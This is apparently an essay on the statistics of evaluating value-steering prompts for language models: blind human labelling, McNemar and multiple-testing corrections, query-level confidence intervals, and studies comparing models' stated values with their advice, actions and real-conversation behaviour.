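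The method depends on how the researcher collects the labels. People should label a random sample of responses from each condition, without knowing which condition a response came from. For a paired comparison, they should label the default and steered responses to the same queries. The researcher also has to tune the judge's prompt on other texts, or the judge will look more accurate on the labelled sample than it is elsewhere. Choosing to label the responses that look most doubtful would invalidate the simple version of the method, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that let the researcher choose which responses to label during the study.

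Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per condition. In the essay study, 30 per topic were enough to remove the false finding (the p-value rose to 0.31). But even with PPI++ and a detector as good as this one, 30 labels would leave a margin of about 13 points on a presence rate of 30%, so the researcher would not have much chance of confirming a real gain.

These methods estimate the rate of benevolence that these particular people would have found, but they cannot settle what counts as benevolence. Arawjo advises using a judge only where people reach at least "substantial" agreement with each other, a kappa of 0.61. Rakshit and colleagues' annotators reached that level, but the two readers of the Russian texts fell just short of it.

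### Testing differences in pairs

Even a perfect detector would find somewhat different rates in two samples of responses, so the researcher also needs to know whether chance could explain a gain. If the default and steered responses answer the same queries, the right test for presence is McNemar's. It ignores every query where the two responses have the same label. Let $b$ be the number of queries where only the steered response has the value, and $c$ the number where only the default one does. If steering has no effect on the labels, a changed pair is equally likely to go either way, and

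$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With the 139 gains and 139 losses above, it is zero. (When $b + c$ is small, researchers compute the probability exactly. Arawjo recommends a variant known as the mid-p test.)

Abbo and Belpaeme report no significance test, and they published totals for each prompt instead of $b$ and $c$, but those totals limit what $b$ and $c$ can be. For benevolence, $b - c$ is 200 and $b + c$ is at most 642, so the statistic is at least 62. The weakest case is conformity, where $b - c$ is 102 and $b + c$ is at most 662, so the statistic is at least 15.7. A value that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 studies, so random variation between dialogues can't explain any of the ten improvements.

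A significant result on McNemar's test doesn't show that the values changed. The test compares the detector's labels, so it can't distinguish a change in the values from a change in the detector's error rates. In the example where specificity fell to 0.5, $b$ would be 307 and $c$ would be 97, giving a statistic of 109 even though benevolence hadn't changed. That is far more significant than the minimum for benevolence in the case study.

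### Queries and repeated responses

Models usually give a different response each time they answer the same query. *evalci* (2026) warns that one model's scores on two runs of an evaluation can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging the scores of several responses per query reduces this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where two responses per query cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses could cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from differences between queries, and only adding more queries can reduce it.

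Five responses to each of 200 queries are therefore not 1,000 independent observations. The simplest solution is to compute one difference $d_i$ per query, the steered average minus the default average, and use

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the } d_i}{\text{number of queries}}}.$$

The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Pairing by query narrows the interval because a query that lends itself to benevolent answers raises both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared increase.

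Another option is to resample by query. A program draws queries at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to each query together, and recomputes the gain. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Reworded versions of the same query, and queries about the same story, should also stay together. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been.

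Arawjo warns that resampling usually gives intervals that are too narrow with fewer than 100 items. Kaplan used it with only 30 questions, each in six wordings, but checked the intervals by sampling each of 40 versions of his models twice and comparing the two samples. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the expected 5%, so they seem to have been about right in his case. Any steering study could do a similar check by running the default prompt twice and measuring the apparent gain between runs.

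Abbo and Belpaeme used temperature 0, which makes this check impossible because a model should then give the same response every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under study. A query that gets a benevolent response 60% of the time at the normal temperature might always get one at temperature 0, or never.

### Ten values at once

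If a researcher tests ten values at the 5% level and steering has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, assuming the tests are independent. A full off-target table for ten values has 90 off-diagonal cells, and on average four or five of them would look significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten values would need a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first failure. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni. All ten of Abbo and Belpaeme's values pass under either method. When the tests share items, such as when a detector checks the same responses for every value, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which accounts for the overlap and so loses less power.

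Choosing the best of several prompts involves the same problem, since the top score is partly due to luck. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets, using random sets of 20 tickets. Picking the top scorer would have chosen an inferior prompt 43% of the time. This is another reason to test the winning prompt on new queries.

### Significant and useful

For the detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the standard error of the gain is 1.7 points with 1,000 queries, one response per condition and 278 changed pairs. A measured gain has to exceed about 3.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected measured gain has to be 2.8 standard errors, or 4.7 points. Because the detector shrinks real differences, that takes a true gain of 6.7 points. With 100 queries, the measured gain has to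 exceed 10 points, and an 80% chance of a significant result takes a true gain of about 21 points. These figures are rough, and all of them would be higher for real responses, which vary more than in this example.

Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the models' varying answers and only 2% to 16% from the judge, and concluded that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would. This is good advice for reducing noise, but he measured the judge's share by having the judge score the same replies twice, so that share doesn't include mistakes the judge repeats.

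Statistical significance doesn't make a gain useful. With 100,000 queries, a measured gain of half a point would be significant, but hardly any user would notice it. The researcher should decide beforehand what gain would be worth having and check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it. An interval from 1 to 9 points excludes zero, but it doesn't show that a prompt achieves a gain of at least 5 points.

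A non-significant change doesn't show that steering left other values alone, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points in how often a model refused. For such cases, he uses the 90% confidence interval to report how large a change the data can't rule out. If the interval for an off-target change in power runs from −2 to 4 points, the researcher can rule out changes larger than 4 points in either direction. If it runs from −15 to 12, "no significant change" is true but nearly useless, because a drop of up to 15 points is still possible.

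### What a report should state

Abbo and Belpaeme propose that every study list its control variables:

- the model's name and version, and any settings changed from the defaults
- the value theory and the list of values
- the detector, its thresholds and which part of the text it reads
- the test dataset, its type and the portion used
- the scores of the baseline prompt and the candidate prompt

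The problems in this section call for several additions, some of which Fiedler and Arawjo also include in their own checklists:

- the exact wording of both prompts and, for a judge, its version and prompt
- the number of queries and of responses per query
- for each value, the number of queries where both responses, neither, only the steered one or only the default one had it
- the detector's sensitivity and specificity in each condition, with intervals
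- how many responses people labelled, how the researcher chose them, and how well the people agreed
- the presence rates before and after correction, and the method of correction
- the gain with its confidence interval, and whether the calculation treated queries or single responses as independent
- the number of comparisons and the correction for multiple testing
- the difference between two runs of the default prompt
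- the smallest gain the study could reliably detect, and the smallest one the researcher had decided would be useful

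## Does a score from test prompts carry over to other behaviour?

A researcher who has steered a model towards benevolence usually has scores from a few hundred test prompts, but users will ask about other things, often at greater length. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts behaviour in another setting. Several relevant studies compare a model's answers to questions about values with the advice it gives, the actions it favours, or the arguments it makes. The agreement is usually weak, but some of the weakness comes from how the researchers measured it.

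### Stated values and advice

Rakshit and colleagues built a test called VALDI from 1,194 scenarios in six existing datasets. They had GPT-4o rewrite these as 4,941 casual requests for advice. Each rewrite of a scenario brings out a different value without naming it.

A model did three tasks for each scenario. It rated each of Schwartz's ten values as one to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about when advising this user. It wrote the advice straight away. In a separate run, it went through four steps of reasoning before writing the advice. ValueJudge then labelled the advice, and the agreement score is the macro-F1 between ratings and labels, with absent values counted as neutral. These are the scores for four models on the same 500 scenarios:

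| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Only GPT-4o answered all 4,941 scenarios, scoring 0.451 without reasoning and 0.422 with it. Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models and raised it in Gemini, and all four changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

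A score of 0.45 makes the mismatch look worse than it is. Macro-F1 gives all three labels equal weight, but GPT-4o chose "discourage" for benevolence in only 0.3% of scenarios. Even if its advice had matched its ratings in every scenario except those, benevolence would have scored no more than about 0.67.

Rakshit and colleagues also measured the distance between the ratings and the advice:

$$D = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |v_k - a_k|$$

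Here $v_k$ is the rating of value $k$, $a_k$ is its label in the advice (both are −1, 0 or +1), and $K$ is 10. GPT-4o's average distance without reasoning was 0.169. Multiplying by 20 gives a total of 3.4 steps across the ten values, where the difference between "encourage" and "neutral" is one step. Each mismatch adds at least one step, so at least 6.6 of the ten values matched exactly, on average.

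Most of the mismatch comes from values missing from the advice, not from advice that contradicts the ratings. GPT-4o rated an average of 4.7 values per scenario as ones to encourage or discourage, but the judge found only 2.0 values in the advice GPT-4o wrote after reasoning. So on average at least 2.7 of the rated values per scenario were missing from the advice, and these account for at least three quarters of the 3.6 steps of distance in that condition. For example, GPT-4o rated benevolence as a value to encourage in 82% of scenarios, but the judge found it in 25% of the replies.

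This gap is less serious than it seems, because the rating task asks about each value in turn and a model can endorse five of them without choosing between them, while a short reply has to prioritise. The judge may also have missed kindness that was only implicit. But a researcher who relied on the ratings would still overestimate by a factor of three how often benevolence appears in replies.

### From reasoning to reply

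Rakshit and colleagues also tracked which values passed from GPT-4o's reasoning into its reply. Their rates work like Abbo and Belpaeme's four groups, with the reasoning as the starting text. If R, L and G are the numbers of retains, losses and gains, P is the number of scenarios where the reasoning contains the value, and A is the number where it doesn't, then

$$\text{survival} = \frac{R}{P}, \qquad \text{suppression} = \frac{L}{P}, \qquad \text{emergence} = \frac{G}{A}.$$

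Survival is the retention rate from earlier, emergence is the gain rate, and suppression is one minus survival. The labels differ in that ValueJudge counts a value as present even when the text opposes it, so a value that the reasoning supports and the reply argues against counts as having survived.

The published counts for GPT-4o give these rates:

| Value | Scenarios with it in the reasoning | Survival | Suppression | Emergence |
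|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4,393 | 68% | 32% | 8.9% |
| Self-direction | 3,684 | 55% | 45% | 11.3% |
| Universalism | 1,655 | 51% | 49% | 1.0% |
| Benevolence | 2,235 | 51% | 49% | 3.6% |
| Tradition | 487 | 40% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Achievement | 1,815 | 38% | 62% | 2.3% |
| Conformity | 2,858 | 35% | 65% | 4.1% |
| Hedonism | 687 | 19% | 81% | 0.6% |
| Power | 1,050 | 17% | 83% | 0.9% |
| Stimulation | 999 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

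Rakshit and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deliberates on self-oriented values but rarely acts on them, while prosocial values carry over to action more consistently. Hedonism, power and stimulation fit this description. But self-direction carried over slightly more often than benevolence, and conformity, which is largely about not upsetting other people, carried over less often than achievement.

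Suppression was also significantly more common than emergence for all ten values, using McNemar's test. In other words, the reasoning contained more values than the reply (4.0 on average, against 2.0). This is unsurprising, since the reasoning has four steps in which to mention them.

Suppression isn't necessarily a failure either. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job, and the reasoning includes the excitement of a fresh start but concludes that the user should stay. Stimulation counts as suppressed, even though weighing a consideration and setting it aside is a normal part of deliberation. Judge errors also raise the suppression rate, because a value will usually count as suppressed if the judge wrongly finds it in the reasoning or overlooks it in the reply.

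### Questionnaires and actions

A questionnaire takes less effort to run than a set of advice scenarios, but its answers can depend on details unrelated to values. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They obtained answers in three ways, using the probability of each option's letter, the probability of the option's full text, and ten written answers per question.

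They then tried three prompt styles, reversed the order of the option letters, and replaced the letters with other labels such as numbers. None of these changes should affect the answers, but all three methods gave unstable answers. The full-text method was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. In some models, reading the probability of "A" with a space before it, instead of without one, changed more than half of the final answers.

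To compare answers with actions, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write ten everyday situations for each question, each with two actions that reflect opposite values. For a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. The two actions are preparing a room and looking for an assisted living facility nearby. GPT-4 removed situations that seemed unrealistic or irrelevant to the question. The models then rated how much they favoured each action.

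The correlation between survey answers and action ratings was usually between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that the survey answers account for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models when Shen and colleagues used written answers, but it was not significant for some of the smaller models.

But the actions in this test follow only loosely from the values. Someone who cares deeply about family could prefer assisted living for a parent who needs nursing. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with people, so it's hard to say how high the correlation should be. Rating a described action is also still a way of answering a questionnaire. A model that approves of preparing the room might act differently if it were managing the family's budget and had to pay for the building work.

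### Short choices and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, examined whether response length matters. They tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after alignment training, on 1,360 everyday dilemmas with labels for 301 values. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it is labelled with honesty, courage, compassion and other values, and keeping quiet is labelled with independence and privacy.

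In the short form, the model only picked an action. Nair and Wang inferred its preferences with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. Each value is a player, and the chosen action's values are the winning team. A value that keeps winning with different teammates gets a high rating.

For the long form, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. The preference for value $v$ is

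$$w_v = -\frac{1}{n_v} \sum_{r=1}^{n_v} \frac{m_r}{k},$$

where $n_v$ is the number of responses that mention $v$, $k$ is the number of arguments in each, and $m_r$ is the place of the first argument in response $r$ that mentions $v$. If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one response and the sixth of ten in another, its score is −0.4.

Nair and Wang found only weak correlations between short-form and long-form preferences, and alignment training strengthened them modestly. Preferences from 10 arguments and from 20 arguments agreed more with each other than either did with preferences from 5. Agreement was lower on 63 questions about public issues, such as guns and automation, than on the everyday dilemmas.

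The short and long forms are also scored differently. TrueSkill uses wins and losses, while the long-form score uses the order in which values appear and ignores every response that doesn't mention the value. A value that comes first in the only response that mentions it therefore outranks one that appears in a thousand responses and usually comes second. This could lower the correlation even if the model's preferences were the same in both forms. It doesn't explain the differences between 5, 10 and 20 arguments as easily, because Nair and Wang scored those in the same way.

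They also found that arguments for values a model preferred less in its short choices tended to be more specific. In some cases the model added counterarguments, and in others more elaborate persuasion seemed necessary. A judge that treats detail as a sign of strong support could therefore score some less-preferred values above more-preferred ones.

### Values in real conversations

In each of these tests, the researchers chose the questions. Huang and colleagues instead started from 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model removed the 56% where the responses relied mainly on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and described in its own words the values that the assistant's responses demonstrated. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping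 the role, the label might be "personal agency".

The extractor recorded users' values only when users stated them outright, partly to protect their privacy. Huang and colleagues then grouped the assistant's values by similarity into 266 clusters, and grouped those into 26 larger clusters and then five broad types: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of decisions about whether a conversation was subjective, and judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time. The second figure is closer to precision than to sensitivity, because it doesn't count the values the extractor missed. Reviewers would also find it hard to reject a label such as "helpfulness", the most common at 23.4% of conversations, for any competent reply. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the Claude models used to label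 Claude's own conversations may have been predisposed to find helpfulness.

The values varied a great deal with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Huang and colleagues measured these associations with adjusted residuals:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - p_v)(1 - p_t)}}$$

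$O$ is how often a value occurs with a task, $E$ is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated, and $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the value's and the task's shares of all occurrences. Suppose that out of 10,000 occurrences, 500 come from relationship advice and 100 are of the value "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, we would expect 5 of the 100 to come from relationship advice. If 30 do, the residual is 11.5, above the study's significance threshold of 4.33.

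Huang and colleagues use residuals to compare the strength of associations between values that aren't equally common, but residuals also depend on how common a value is. If "healthy boundaries" occurred 1,000 times, 300 of them in relationship advice, it would still be six times as frequent there as expected, but the residual would be 38. A large residual is strong evidence that an association exists, but the ratio of observed to expected counts, $O/E$, is a better measure of its size.

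"Transparency" was the steadiest value across tasks, but it still varied a lot. Its standard deviation was 1.23 times its mean (a coefficient of variation of 1.23), though part of that variation could come from some tasks being more common than others.

The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. Responses to users who expressed authenticity often expressed it too, while responses to users who valued deception tended to express "ethical integrity" and "honesty". Among interactions where the user expressed a value, Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value in 20.1% of supportive interactions and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted the user's values. Some of this mirroring may come from the extractor, which read both sides of the conversation and could have attributed to Claude a value that only the user had expressed.

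Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. The paper presents these percentages as shares of the conversations in which users expressed values, but all the categories add up to only 64.3%, so the percentages must be shares of the whole sample. When users did express values, Claude supported them in about 66% of conversations and resisted them in about 8%. Polite, neutral test prompts would reveal little about how a model responds to users who praise rule-breaking.

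### Why real conversations lack a baseline

These data describe what Claude expressed to the people who used it that week, but they can't show what caused it. Each user received one response to each message, so there is no default response to compare it with. Users also chose the tasks, and different models may attract different users.

A change in what users ask about can therefore change how often a value appears, as a change of topic can in a steering study. If more people asked for relationship advice after a company released a new model, the company could easily attribute the resulting rise in "healthy boundaries" to the model.

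Comparing conversations within each task would help, but users may still ask different questions. Later turns cause a further problem, because an assistant's first reply influences what the user writes next. Huang and colleagues didn't record whether the user or the assistant expressed a value first.

A company could solve most of this by randomly assigning users to the default or the steered version. The two groups would then start out alike on average, and any later differences in what they wrote would be part of the effect. Researchers without access to users could give both versions the opening messages of real conversations. That makes the comparison fair for the first reply but leaves out the rest of the conversation.

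### Poor instruments or real differences

These mismatches may occur because the instruments are too poor to find values that are in fact consistent, or because the values a model expresses depend on the situation.

When an answer changes because the options have different labels, the instrument is to blame, since nothing relevant to the question has changed. Random errors also weaken correlations between tests. If we call the correlation between two repetitions of a test its reliability, then

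$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{q_1 q_2},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. An observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true one of 0.6 if both reliabilities are 0.5, but only 0.33 if both are 0.9. The first result would suggest poor instruments and the second a real difference between settings.

Two of the studies give some idea of how reliable their measurements are. Nair and Wang sampled ten long responses from each model under the same conditions and found that OLMo's preferences varied a lot from sample to sample, so its long answers could hardly have matched its short choices. Shen and colleagues averaged over prompt styles and option labels before comparing answers with actions. That should have removed much of the noise from the survey answers, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the low correlations they found.

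There is also good evidence that the values a model expresses depend on the situation. Huang and colleagues used the same extractor for every task and still found large differences between tasks. Some of those differences could come from the extractor confusing topics with values, but we would expect a model, like a person, to express different values when giving advice about a marriage than when discussing a war.

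The situation only partly determines a model's answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that each model's answers clustered around a centre, and that for 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of the people in any one country. They explain a model's answers as the joint result of its weights, the prompt and any reasoning before the answer. On this view, an average over many situations can be stable even though it predicts single responses poorly.

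Mismatches between test scores and other behaviour probably come from both noisy tests and values that change with the situation, and VALDI's results fit both explanations. Judge errors and the limited room in a short reply account for part of its mismatch, but asking for reasoning changed the agreement even with the same scenarios and judge. Researchers can reduce noise by using more wordings and a better detector. If the values change with the situation, more wordings of the same question won't help, and researchers should test several situations and report them separately.

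### Whether gains carry over

Most of these results concern levels, but for a researcher who steers models, the more important question is whether a gain carries over. A gain can carry over even when the levels differ. Suppose steering raises the share of scenarios where a model says it would encourage benevolence from 80% to 90%, and the share of replies that express benevolence from 25% to 35%. The two shares are 55 points apart before and after steering, but both rise by 10 points.

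Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told models to answer as someone from one of six countries and measured how far the answers moved toward that country's survey results. In most models, the shift was largest when measured from the probabilities of the option letters. The written answers of Falcon, Mistral and the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed much less. A gain in option probabilities can therefore overstate the gain in the text users see.

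Rakshit and colleagues tried to bring GPT-4o's replies closer to its stated values, either by correcting the reasoning before the model wrote its reply or by rewriting the reply. Correcting the reasoning raised agreement only from 0.432 to 0.444, while rewriting the reply raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. The program that made the corrections used the same judge that scored the results, so some of the larger gain may reflect that judge's biases. In blind comparisons that excluded ties, people preferred the rewritten replies 65% of the time and those from corrected reasoning 60%. With only 60 scenarios per comparison, chance could explain the 60%.

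A direct test would measure the gain from each of several steering prompts, on both the test questions and opening messages from real users, by comparing the steered responses with default responses to the same queries. If the prompts rank in roughly the same order on both sets, the test questions are good enough for choosing between prompts, even if the gains are smaller on real messages. If the order changes, the researcher should choose the prompt using the real messages.
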